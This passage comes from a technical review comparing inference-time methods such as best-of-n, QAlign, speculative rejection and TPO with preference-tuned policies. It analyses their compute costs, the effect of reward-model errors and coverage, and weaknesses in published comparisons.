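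It isn't clear why the method works as well as it does. Only one of the three draft models scored higher after DPO than its SFT version, so the other two were hardly "well aligned" by the judge's standard. In tests with a 13-billion-parameter model, the best results also came from a modified replacement rule that the proof doesn't cover. These results are from single runs, and the theory may not explain them.

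### Revising whole drafts

QAlign, Faria and Smith's draft-revising search from the first section, comes closest to allowing a fair comparison with a tuned policy. When the old and new drafts differ in length, the acceptance probability also includes the ratio of the old length to the new one. Faria and Smith set β so that the search accepted about half the revisions on a sample of math questions, which keeps it from getting stuck on one draft.

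QAlign treats all the drafts in its chain as samples from the ideal policy π* and takes a majority vote on their final answers, rather than returning the draft with the highest score. For open-ended responses, which have no final answer to count, it returns the draft whose wording overlaps most with the others.

The test used Tülu 3. The comparison is well matched because both methods start from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model and the reward model was trained on the data used for DPO. Each method got 1,024 samples per question.

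| Test | SFT, best-of-n | SFT, voting | SFT, QAlign | DPO, voting | QAlign's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 55.8 | +2.2 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 87.9 | −0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 45.4 | +6.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 | −0.2 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 75.4 | 76.2 | −0.8 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 67.1 | 65.6 | +1.5 |

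QAlign's lead in the average comes from two tests, MATH500 and TruthfulQA. Its 2.2-point lead on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, amounts to 11 problems and could easily be chance. Without TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the average lead would be 0.3 points, and with both tests removed DPO would be ahead by 0.4. The claim that QAlign outperforms DPO therefore depends largely on TruthfulQA, where QAlign was clearly better, since the two were about level on the other four tests.

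QAlign generates only about half as many tokens as independent sampling, but it also needs a reward model, which voting doesn't. If the 8-billion-parameter reward model reuses its cache for the unchanged part of the draft, the inference budgets are almost equal: QAlign uses as much compute as 733 single samples, and voting with the DPO model uses 732. If the reward model reprocesses the whole draft each time, QAlign's total rises to about 1,390, nearly twice as much.

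Faria and Smith leave the compute for DPO training out of the comparison, but training compute hardly affects the result unless the system will answer only a few hundred prompts. By the larger of the two estimates for Tülu 3, DPO training took as much compute as answering about 2,800 prompts in this way. Training the reward model, which QAlign needs, took as much as answering about 2,100 prompts.

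The size of the budget matters much more. With few samples, voting on the DPO model's answers had the lower error rate. It then levelled off while QAlign kept improving, but QAlign overtook it only at large budgets. So this experiment favours tuning for small budgets and slightly favours QAlign at around 700 single samples per prompt, which is more compute than all but a few applications could spare.

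Most of the improvement over a single answer came from voting rather than alignment. Faria and Smith report that QAlign raised average accuracy by 57% relative to one sample, which puts one sample from the SFT model at about 43%. Voting raised this to 62.3% without any preference data. Compared with voting alone, QAlign added 4.8 points and DPO added 3.3. Best-of-n did worst, but its accuracy peaked at a smaller n, so comparing methods at a fixed 1,024 samples puts it at a disadvantage. The table has no result for QAlign on the DPO model, which would show whether the two gains are additive.

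A separate experiment on school math used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reward model trained for the task, and up to 4,096 solutions per problem. Best-of-n beat QAlign for part of that range before declining, so this simpler method can be the better choice with a good reward model and a moderate budget. The experiment did not include a tuned policy for comparison.

### Stopping weak candidates early

A less drastic change to best-of-n is to stop generating bad candidates early. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) starts with far more responses than the GPU could hold at full length. When GPU memory is nearly full, the algorithm scores the unfinished responses with an ordinary reward model and drops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue until memory runs short again. The algorithm returns the highest-scoring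 finished response.

This works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example with 1,000 responses, Sun and colleagues scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The response with the best final score already scored well at 256 tokens. Dropping every response with a lower early score would have saved 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same answer. In practice nobody knows that threshold in advance, so the algorithm drops a fixed share of responses.

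The reported savings are larger than that. With Llama-3-8B, the new method on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to reach in about the same time. But these are savings in GPU time, and part of them comes from keeping the GPU's memory full. The software also differed, since best-of-n ran on a standard library function and the new method ran on a purpose-built system.

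A rough FLOP count gives a smaller figure. If 64 candidates start and half of those remaining stop after every 100 tokens, four finish, and the average length per starting candidate is 194 tokens instead of 500. With a reward model as large as the policy and a cache for both methods, compute falls from the equivalent of 92 single samples to 36, a factor of 2.6. Without a cache for the reward model, it falls only from 110 to 86, because the reward model processes the surviving responses again at every cut.

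GPT-4-Turbo also compared the answers with those of best-of-120:

| Win rate against best-of-120 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-960 | 67.5% | 59.2% | 50.4% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative rejection | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

For Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection did far better than best-of-3,840. More samples wouldn't have closed the gap, because best-of-n had stopped improving by then. Dropping responses that start badly must therefore change which kind of answer is selected, and in this case GPT-4-Turbo rated the resulting answers higher. For Mistral-7B, the result was the opposite.

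The Instruct model, the only one of the three with preference training, gained least from additional samples. Its win rate rose only 3.4 points with a 32-fold increase, from 120 to 3,840. Speculative rejection also saved less compute on this model, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its shorter responses, because they leave fewer chances to drop candidates. They don't compare the Instruct model's single answers with searches on the base model, so their results don't show how much search would match preference training. The paper bases its statement that best-of-n matches post-training on AlpacaFarm, where PPO did better than best-of-n with human judges.

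### Training on the answers a search finds

A developer can also train the policy to write the answers from a guided search directly. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) did this in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, using a version of Controlled Decoding for conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each goal has its own value function. For every block, the search draws 16 candidates of 16 tokens and finds the weighting of the goals that makes the candidates score worst overall. It then keeps the candidate with the highest value under that weighting, so it tends to improve whichever goal is doing badly.

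They then fine-tuned the same starting model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on answers from the search. For comparison, they also tuned the starting model with GRPO and DPO, weighting the two goals equally. GPT-4o rated each answer on both goals. The win rate below compares the worse of the two ratings for each method's answer with the worse of the two for the starting model's answer.

| Method | Worst-case win rate | KL (nats) |
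|---|---|---|
| Blockwise search, worst-case weights | 59.1% | at most 27.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the search's answers | 57.9% | 8.5 |
| Blockwise search, equal weights | 57.6% | at most 28.1 |
| GRPO | 54.6% | 336 |
| DPO | 52.8% | 0.5 |

The search beat GRPO by 4.5 points, but generating 16 candidates for every block uses as much compute as 11.7 single samples, not counting scoring. The search's measured time per token was about ten times that of a single sample. The fine-tuned copy kept most of the search's gain and outperformed both the GRPO and DPO models while using no more inference compute than they did.

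Neither baseline looks well tuned, judging by the KL column. DPO had hardly moved from the starting model, while GRPO had moved 336 nats, and better settings might have closed the gap of three to five points. Even so, the copy scores only 1.2 points below the search and needs none of its extra compute at inference. This is a much better result than in AlpacaFarm, where fine-tuning on best-of-n's answers lost most of the gain according to human judges, though here the judge was a language model.

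## When no number of samples is enough

An n* can be missing from published results for two reasons. The picker may return bad answers even when the samples include good ones. Or the reference policy may produce good answers so rarely that a realistic number of samples seldom contains one. A better picker fixes only the first problem.

### Comparing the practical picker with a perfect one

A small change to the ibuprofen example shows the first problem. Suppose the reference policy backs up the wrong answer with an invented study once in a thousand answers, and the picker scores that answer above the careful one. The tuned policy now gives the careful answer 98% of the time, and everything else stays the same.

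| n | Careful answers, practical picker | Careful answers, perfect picker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 79% | 79% |
| 24 | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 90.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | over 99.9% |

With the practical picker, best-of-n peaks at 24 samples and never reaches 98%. By n = 1,000, most sets of samples contain the invented study, and the picker returns it whenever it is present. With a perfect picker, n* is 18, so the samples do include good answers and the shortfall comes only from the picking.

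If even a perfect picker falls short, the reference policy is the problem, at least up to the largest n tested. A language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, unless the sampling settings cut off the unlikely ones. A perfect picker would therefore find a good answer eventually. If each sample is good with probability p, reaching a success rate of T takes

n = log(1 − T)/log(1 − p)

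samples. For T = 98%, that is 18 samples at p = 20%, about 3,900 at one in a thousand, and 3.9 million at one in a million. A bad picker can put a level of quality out of reach altogether, while poor coverage makes it expensive.

A short test can't distinguish a rare answer from an impossible one. If 32 samples contain no good answer, p could still be as high as about 9% (the upper end of a 95% interval), in which case 42 samples would be enough. In Bhatnagar's image study, the reference policy failed some position prompts in 128 tries but solved them in 1,024.

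### How reward errors limit best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how good best-of-n can be when the reward model is imperfect. They compare it with a target policy, such as one that always gives the careful answer, and call the shortfall in average true reward its regret. The result depends on two quantities:

ε² = average of (reward model's score − true reward)² over the reference policy's responses,

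C = average of π_target(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the target policy's responses.

C measures coverage, and a larger C means poorer coverage. In the ibuprofen example, a target policy that is always careful has C = 1/0.2 = 5. If R is the highest possible reward and n is large enough compared with C, then the regret of best-of-n is at most about

R·C/n + ε√n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term falls with n because larger sets of samples are more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Its average squared error can therefore be as large as nε², which allows an average error of ε√n. The reward model may be accurate on typical responses, but with a large n the picker increasingly returns unusual ones.

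The two terms balance when n is about (R·C/ε)^(2/3). In the example, suppose a careful answer is worth 1, any other answer is worth 0, and the picker's only error is scoring the invented study just above 1. Then ε² is 0.001 and the formula gives n ≈ 29, close to the actual peak at 24. The match is partly luck because the formula leaves out constants.

Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems the regret grows with √n, even when coverage is good. The fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured, and that QAlign's best-of-n baseline showed, is therefore more than a weakness of particular reward models. On some problems, no choice of n gets the regret below roughly ε^(2/3), while the best possible method gets it down to about ε√C. With ε = 0.01 and C near 1, these values are about 0.05 and 0.01.

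Their own method, inference-time pessimism, reaches the lower figure. It gives each response a weight proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × max(0, r(x, y) − λ),

where λ is a threshold that depends on a chosen strength of regularisation. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the solution to the RLHF objective weights responses exponentially, so a rare, overrated response gains less. At a fixed strength, the guarantee holds however many samples the method draws. According to Huang and colleagues, training with the same kind of penalty can reach the same limit, so reward errors and poor coverage constrain training as well as sampling.

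They tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and a budget of 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer, with best-of-n first and pessimism second.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (math and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
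| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The choice of reward model matters far more than the choice between best-of-n and pessimism. With the weakest reward model, 8,192 samples give a worse result on GSM8K than a single answer. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting but didn't look for the best n. Even so, many of the differences are within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that in this case best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

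### The reply based on win rates

Comparisons of aligned models usually report win rates, and judging by win rate changes the analysis. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that people supply preferences between pairs of responses, so nobody observes a true numerical reward. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error but not which response best-of-n returns. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the reward model's error, δ, by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two responses from the reference policy.

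They also measure coverage differently. For a number M, let E(M) be the total amount by which the target policy's probabilities exceed M times the reference policy's. For the always-careful target, E(M) is 1 − 0.2M until M reaches 5, then zero. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in win rate compared with the target policy is at most

n·δ + E(n).

They also prove that for any method that works from samples and scores, there are problems where it can't do much better than the best value of this sum. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The cases where it did poorly in the earlier analysis rely on a few rare responses with high true rewards, which affect the average reward a lot but hardly affect the win rate.

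Sriraman and Block agree with Huang and colleagues that a large n still causes trouble. In the example, best-of-10,000 almost always returns the invented study, which is as bad as any other wrong answer and wins only 15% of comparisons. They propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M by score, with M fixed. With N = 100 and M = 10, this would give a careful answer about 99% of the time, compared with 90.5% for best-of-100. Raising N further only makes the cutoff more precise. With unlimited samples, this is the same policy as rewind-and-repeat from the KL section, with a pass rate of 1/M.

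Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the main choice where a developer can tune n, because their variant needs tuning too. But "optimal" in these results ignores constant factors, and a constant factor can determine whether n* exists. In the example, best-of-n never exceeds 97.2%, so it can't match the tuned policy's 98%, while the variant exceeds 98%. Their work is also theoretical, and they report no experiments measuring how large such gaps are in practice.

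### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Tails

As n grows, soft best-of-n, the randomised version from the KL section, approaches the solution to the RLHF objective for its β, so it has a fixed target, unlike ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the regret of both methods. For ordinary best-of-n, the bound depends on the reward model's largest error on any response, however rare. For soft best-of-n, it depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight, plus a term that grows with β. Smoothing therefore helps when the worst errors are much larger than typical ones, but with an accurate reward model it only lowers quality.

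In a small test consistent with this, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered prompts from a safety dataset, and a language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell at a large number of samples, and smoothing reduced the drop.

How much smoothing helps depends on the gaps between scores. The next table uses the original scores of 2, 1 and 0 for careful, vague and wrong answers, and gives the invented study a score of 3. Each rule uses its best setting, and all except best-of-n have unlimited samples.

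| Rule | Setting | Careful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 24 | 97.2% |
| Soft best-of-n | β = 0.32 | 81.5% |
| Inference-time pessimism | λ = 1 | 99.0% |
| Random pick from the top fifth | M = 5 | 99.5% |

Soft best-of-n does worst here because a β small enough to rule out vague answers also favours the invented study. If the invented study scored 2.1 instead of 3, soft best-of-n would reach 98.8%. The results for best-of-n and the random pick from the top fifth would stay the same, because those rules use only the ranking. A developer can also combine a small β with a limited n, which becomes ordinary best-of-n as β approaches zero.

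Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between soft best-of-n and pessimism separately for each prompt. Their choice depends on how the scores are spread near the maximum. If high scores are rare, they favour soft best-of-n, since it is more likely to return one of the few outstanding responses. If many responses score close to the maximum, they favour pessimism, because there is less to gain from chasing the very top score and more risk that it is a mistake. (Confusingly, they call this second case "heavy-tailed".) For each prompt, they estimate a number κ from roughly the top √n scores, which is larger when more scores crowd near the maximum. They then set

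α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is usually the median κ across prompts. At α = 1 the rule is soft best-of-n, at α = 2 it is their version of pessimism, and values in between mix the two.

Hsu and colleagues tested three reference policies with 2 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, and a smaller one on AlpacaFarm's instructions. They used up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved and then declined as n grew, while pessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than pessimism and avoided the later decline seen with best-of-n and soft best-of-n.

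The comparison with pessimism may be too favourable. The paper's formula for pessimism has no threshold λ, so every response with a positive score keeps some weight. In the ibuprofen example, that version can give at most 44% careful answers, compared with 99% for the original. If the experiments used the formula as written, the missing threshold could explain part of the early levelling off. The estimate of κ is also noisy below about 50 samples. At the text lengths used earlier, drawing and scoring 50 responses takes as much compute as 86 single samples if the reward model is as large as the policy. None of these tests includes a tuned policy, so they don't show whether a better selection rule would have produced an n* where best-of-n had none.

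### Why a shared reward model isn't neutral

Best-of-n and RL use different information from a reward model, even when both are given the same one to make the comparison fair. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses. If that ranking is always correct, best-of-n returns the best of the n samples. RL also depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that RL is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, because the gradient then nearly vanishes. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, and it can be fast with a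 very inaccurate one that happens to single out a good response.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its preferences, each using a different mixture of responses from the policy and from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards while keeping their order. All the scores were on a common scale, so units alone don't explain the differences in variance. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

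| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward, but with longer training its benefits levelled off and could reverse. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

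For best-of-n, the version with smaller gaps picks perfectly. Someone who used it for both methods would find a small n*, mostly because RL had learned so little. With the first reward model in the table, RL would learn quickly, but best-of-n would rely on a model that gets a third of pairs wrong, so n* would be larger or might not exist. Both comparisons would look fair because each uses the same reward model for both methods. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one policy isn't always the best for another, so the same problem arises when a study uses one reward model across several policies.

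Sharing a reward model is still the right way to give both methods the same information. But researchers should also report the variance of its scores and train until the policy stops improving. DPO needs no reward model during training, so these results don't apply to it directly.

### When the reference policy rarely writes the answer

The evidence on the second problem comes almost entirely from RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as math, rather than from preference tuning. A program supplies the reward on these tasks, so selection among samples can be close to perfect, and any shortfall comes from the reference policy.

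In the best-known result, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave the base model and the RL model k attempts at each problem and counted the problems that at least one attempt solved. The RL model was ahead with one attempt, but the base model overtook it with hundreds. On the math benchmarks AIME24 and MATH500, with k up to 1,024, only the RL model could solve 0–1% of the problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes the base model's existing solutions more likely but adds no new reasoning.

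With a perfect picker, the k at which the two curves cross is an upper limit on n*. It isn't n* itself, because both models get k attempts there. If the base model catches up at k = 300, its 300 attempts do as well as the RL model's 300, and therefore at least as well as one attempt by the RL model. So n* is at most 300, and it may be far smaller.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a very different figure in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*. They used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B to write vector graphics code that draws pictures. The reward was a vision model's score for how well each picture matched its caption. They compared the best of N pictures from several stages of training. Later stages scored higher at every N, but their lead shrank as N grew. If the trend continued in a straight line, earlier stages would catch up somewhere between a million and 100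 million samples. Chen and colleagues conclude that sampling can't realistically replace RL on this task.

There are several reasons not to take these numbers as an exchange rate:

- They come from extrapolation, and a small change in slope would move the crossing a long way.
- The starting point was the model after 30 training steps, not the untrained model.
- The score was the training reward itself, so some of the lead could come from exploiting its mistakes.
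- Both sides get N samples at the crossing, so the number needed to match a single picture from the trained model could be much lower.

The improvement is real, though. On a separate test of whether drawings had the right objects, colours and positions, the score rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. A model that starts this low produces few good drawings to pick from, whereas the base models in the math experiments could already solve many of the problems. Even the lower end of the range would be impractical. At the text lengths used earlier, generating a million samples for one prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model takes nearly half the compute of Tülu 3's entire DPO training.

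More recent evidence comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, a comparison of 20 released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the models they started from. Unlike the base models that Yue and colleagues studied, these starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. Each model answered every physics or math problem eight times. Yang divided the change in single-answer accuracy into three parts:

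- finishing: answering before the token limit;
- reliability: being right more often after finishing;
- reach: solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and only five of these (3.5%) still counted as solved only by the RL model after the models tried again or Yang read the solutions. Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would miss all eight about two-thirds of the time. The test therefore counts many problems as new that a few more samples would have solved, which makes the small reach more convincing.

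On physics, the other two parts, finishing and reliability, depended on the token limit used in training. For four RL models, the starting model often ran out of tokens at that limit. Finishing added an average of 7.8 points for these four, and reliability added 0.2. For the other sixteen, finishing added 0.2 points and reliability added 3.2.

Allowing more tokens per sample can replace some RL training without increasing the number of samples. Yang chose problems on which an RL model beat its starting model at a limit of 4,000 tokens, using half the answers to choose the problems and the rest to measure the scores. The RL models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 0.80. On problems chosen in the same way at 8,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 improved the starting models' score from 0.38 to 0.59, still short of the RL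 models' 0.65. A comparison that fixes a short limit and varies only the number of samples would miss this option.

Yang also cites Karan and Du (2025) on power sampling, which needs no training. It samples answers from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, in which likely answers become even more likely, and it reproduces much of RL's gain. Yang cites a contrary report that prolonged RL expands the set of problems a model can solve. The dispute isn't settled, but for models that are already competent, most of the evidence suggests that RL makes good answers more frequent rather than newly possible.

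### How far this carries over to preference tuning

Preference tuning usually has a less demanding standard than a math test. If the judge measures win rates against the reference policy, it always ranks some of that policy's responses near the top. When the picker agrees with the judge and there are no ties, one tuned answer is worth 19 samples at a win rate of 95% and 99 samples at 99%, by the earlier formula. Under these conditions, n* exists even with poor coverage, unless the tuned policy wins every comparison.

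WebGPT illustrates how much the required number of samples depends on the picker. Its RL policy won 58% of comparisons with the reference policy. A picker that ranked answers exactly as the judges did would have needed only two samples to match that, but the estimate with the actual reward model was four to six. Because people disagree with each other, no real picker could quite get down to two. The picker also seems to explain why AlpacaFarm's human comparison has no n*, since quality there fell at large n.

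Coverage matters more when preference tuning has to teach something the reference policy almost never does, such as refusing certain requests or always using an unfamiliar format. The judge then applies a fixed standard, as in the checkable tasks. If the reference policy refuses such a request in one of every 10,000 samples, best-of-n needs about 23,000 samples to refuse 90% of the time, even with a perfect picker. SFT on example refusals would probably fix this with far less compute, but best-of-n would then be sampling from a different reference policy.

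## Why published comparisons disagree

Studies disagree about how many samples it takes to match one answer from a tuned policy. Estimates include two, five, and at least 64, and some work finds that no number is enough. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between tasks and reward models. The rest comes from what researchers count and how they judge quality, and readers can often correct for that using the papers' own numbers. Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) involves several of these choices at once, so it is a useful first case.

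### Revising answers with written feedback

TPO is a guided search in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. In its standard setting, *Test-Time Preference Optimization* uses these steps:

1. The reference policy writes five responses, and a reward model scores them.
2. The policy reads the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and writes a critique of their strengths and weaknesses.
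3. It turns the critique into suggestions for improving the better response.
4. It follows the suggestions to write five new responses, which the reward model also scores.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run once more, using the best and worst responses so far. The search then returns the highest-scoring of all 15.

The paper calls the critique a "textual loss" and the suggestions a "textual gradient", but no weights change.

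The reference policy is the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. The main tuned policy is the same model after DPO on 64,000 prompts. The SFT model generated five responses per prompt, and the reward model that guides TPO selected the best and worst as a training pair. TPO and DPO are well matched here because they start from the same checkpoint and use the same reward model. The other tuned policy, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, is a looser comparison because Meta trained it separately on its own data.

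In the table, Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| DPO, one answer | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Instruct, one answer | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| SFT with TPO, 15 responses | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
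| SFT with TPO, 120 responses | 55.7 | 37.8 | 77.5 | 71.8 |
| Instruct with TPO, 15 responses | 48.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 71.6 |

With 15 responses, TPO beats DPO in every column and beats Instruct in every column except the length-controlled win rate. On AlpacaEval 2, controlling for length cuts TPO's lead over DPO from 17.4 points to 0.7 and turns its 5.6-point lead over Instruct into a 3.9-point deficit. One likely reason is that the critiques encourage longer answers. In one of the paper's examples, about finding water in the desert, the suggestions are to add more examples, limitations, tips and sources.

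On two other benchmarks, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, the reported result is the average score from the reward model that guides TPO, so the same model both selects the responses and scores them. This doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, because the HH-RLHF score was higher when Tülu 3's reward model guided the search instead (0.1 rather than −0.6).

TPO also needs a policy that can act on criticism. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward model's scores fell as the rounds went on.

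### One query against a whole training run

The paper puts TPO at 9.3 petaFLOPs per query and DPO training at 72,840 petaFLOPs, and describes the first as "less than 0.01%" of the second. The ratio is 0.013%, but more importantly, TPO uses its compute on every query, while DPO training happens once. By these figures, TPO has used as much compute as the training run after about 7,800 queries. The tuned model also uses about 0.6 petaFLOPs to answer each query, which moves the break-even point to about 8,400.

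The paper's six benchmarks contain 3,455 prompts, so running TPO on all of them once would take 44% of the compute for DPO training. The version with 120 responses would use as much compute as DPO training after about 1,000 prompts, assuming compute grows with the number of responses.

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison for a related method, TSAN. In each round, the policy analyses the four best responses so far, merges their strengths into a new response, criticises it, and writes four revisions. Mo and colleagues estimate that TSAN uses 11.78 petaFLOPs per query, or 0.016% of the same 72,840 petaFLOPs of training compute. TSAN would therefore match the training compute after about 6,200 queries.

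Both estimates also seem to leave out the critiques, suggestions and analyses generated during the search. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 0.62 petaFLOPs to process 4,096 tokens. TPO's estimate is exactly 15 times that figure, and TPO writes 15 responses. TSAN's is exactly 19 times, and TSAN writes 19 responses in three rounds. The estimates therefore appear to count only the responses, each at the maximum length.

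A rough recount that includes those steps assumes the usual 200-token prompt and 500-token responses, with 500 tokens for each critique, set of suggestions or analysis. Each call after the first responses has 1,500 input tokens, except for TSAN's analysis and merging calls, which have 2,500 and 3,000. With the 8-billion-parameter reward model included, TPO uses as much compute as 28 single samples and TSAN as much as 65. TSAN therefore uses more than twice as much compute as TPO, but only about a quarter more in the published figures.

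The DPO figure needs a similar correction. It is close to what the 8P rule gives for one 2,048-token sequence per preference pair, although DPO trains on both responses in the pair. It also seems to omit the five responses that the SFT model wrote for each prompt. At the text lengths used here, training takes about 50,000 petaFLOPs, and generating and scoring the responses takes another 28,000. The total of 78,000 is close to the published figure only by coincidence. On this basis, TPO takes about 2.8 petaFLOPs per query, and the break-even point rises to about 29,000 queries.

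The paper's comparison with best-of-n is more convincing. GPT-4 preferred TPO's answers to those of best-of-30 65.2% of the time and to those of best-of-60 57.5% of the time. TPO generates half as many responses as best-of-30, but with its critiques it uses the compute of 28 single samples, which is close to best-of-30's 25 and a little over half of best-of-60's 50. Some of TPO's advantage could still come from GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

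The same compute would also pay for best-of-33 from the DPO model, but the benchmark results include only its single answers.

### What a second set of results adds

Mo and colleagues also reran TPO and the tuned models, with the 70-billion-parameter models compressed to four bits per weight. Scores were much lower; on MATH-500, for example, the SFT model got 22.0% instead of 61.8%. The tests probably differed in some other way too, because Mistral-Small, which their results don't list as compressed, also fell, from 57.6% to 27.6%. Scores from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

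Comparisons within the rerun are still informative. TPO with three rounds again beat Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 without length control (20.2% against 18.2%) but lost with length control (18.0% against 21.7%). TSAN trailed Instruct on both measures, although the paper's abstract describes it as outperforming that model. TSAN did beat Instruct on Arena-Hard 2 and MATH-500.

In one passage, the paper also calls TPO a "strong training-time baseline" and cites TSAN's similar scores as evidence that TSAN matches training. TPO changes no weights, so the comparison is between two inference-time methods.

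### The main comparisons on a common basis

The last column below divides the inference compute of the search or best-of-n by that of the tuned side. This ratio excludes training compute, uses the same text lengths as before, and assumes that scorers keep their caches. The two columns headed "counted" show what the original comparison included.

| Comparison | Policy / scorer size | Candidates | Scoring counted | Training counted | Tuned side's samples | Judge | Reported winner | Compute ratio |
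|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues, RL | 175B / 175B | 64 | no | no | 1 | people | best-of-n | about 64 |
| Dubois and colleagues, PPO, human labels | 7B / 7B | 16 (probably) | no | separately | 1 | people | PPO | 28 |
| Dubois and colleagues, PPO, GPT-4 labels | 7B / 7B | 1,024 | no | separately | 1 | GPT-4 | best-of-n | 1,756 |
| Ivison and colleagues, PPO on school math | 13B / 13B | 16 | no | no | 1 | correct answers | best-of-n | 28 |
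| Ivison and colleagues, PPO on chat | 13B / 13B | 16 | no | no | 1 | language model | PPO | 28 |
| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO on dialogue | 2.8B / unknown | 128 | no | no | 1 | GPT-4 | DPO, or level | 92 plus scoring |
| Gao and colleagues, PPO at equal KL | 1.2B / 3M–3B | up to 60,000 | no | no | 1 | 6B reward model | best-of-n | up to 43,000–193,000 |
| Mudgal and colleagues, online DPO on length | unknown, same size | 4–16 per block | no | no | 4–16 | token count | search | 2 |
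| Han and colleagues, DPO on chat | 7B / 7B | 20 tokens per step | yes | no | 1 | GPT-4 | search | 16 |
| Han and colleagues, PPO on summaries | 7B / 7B | 20 tokens per step | yes | no | tree search | GPT-4 | search | about 1 |
| Faria and Smith, DPO | 8B / 8B | 1,024 | unknown | no | 1,024 | mostly correct answers | search | 1.0 |
| *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, DPO | 70B / 8B | 15 | apparently not | whole run against one query | 1, not counted | mixed | search | 28 |
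| Mo and colleagues, Instruct | 70B / 8B | 19 | apparently not | whole run against one query | 1, not counted | mixed | search | 65 |

Whenever search or best-of-n beats a single tuned answer in this table, it uses at least 16 times as much inference compute. The results therefore don't show that extra sampling makes better use of compute than training does.

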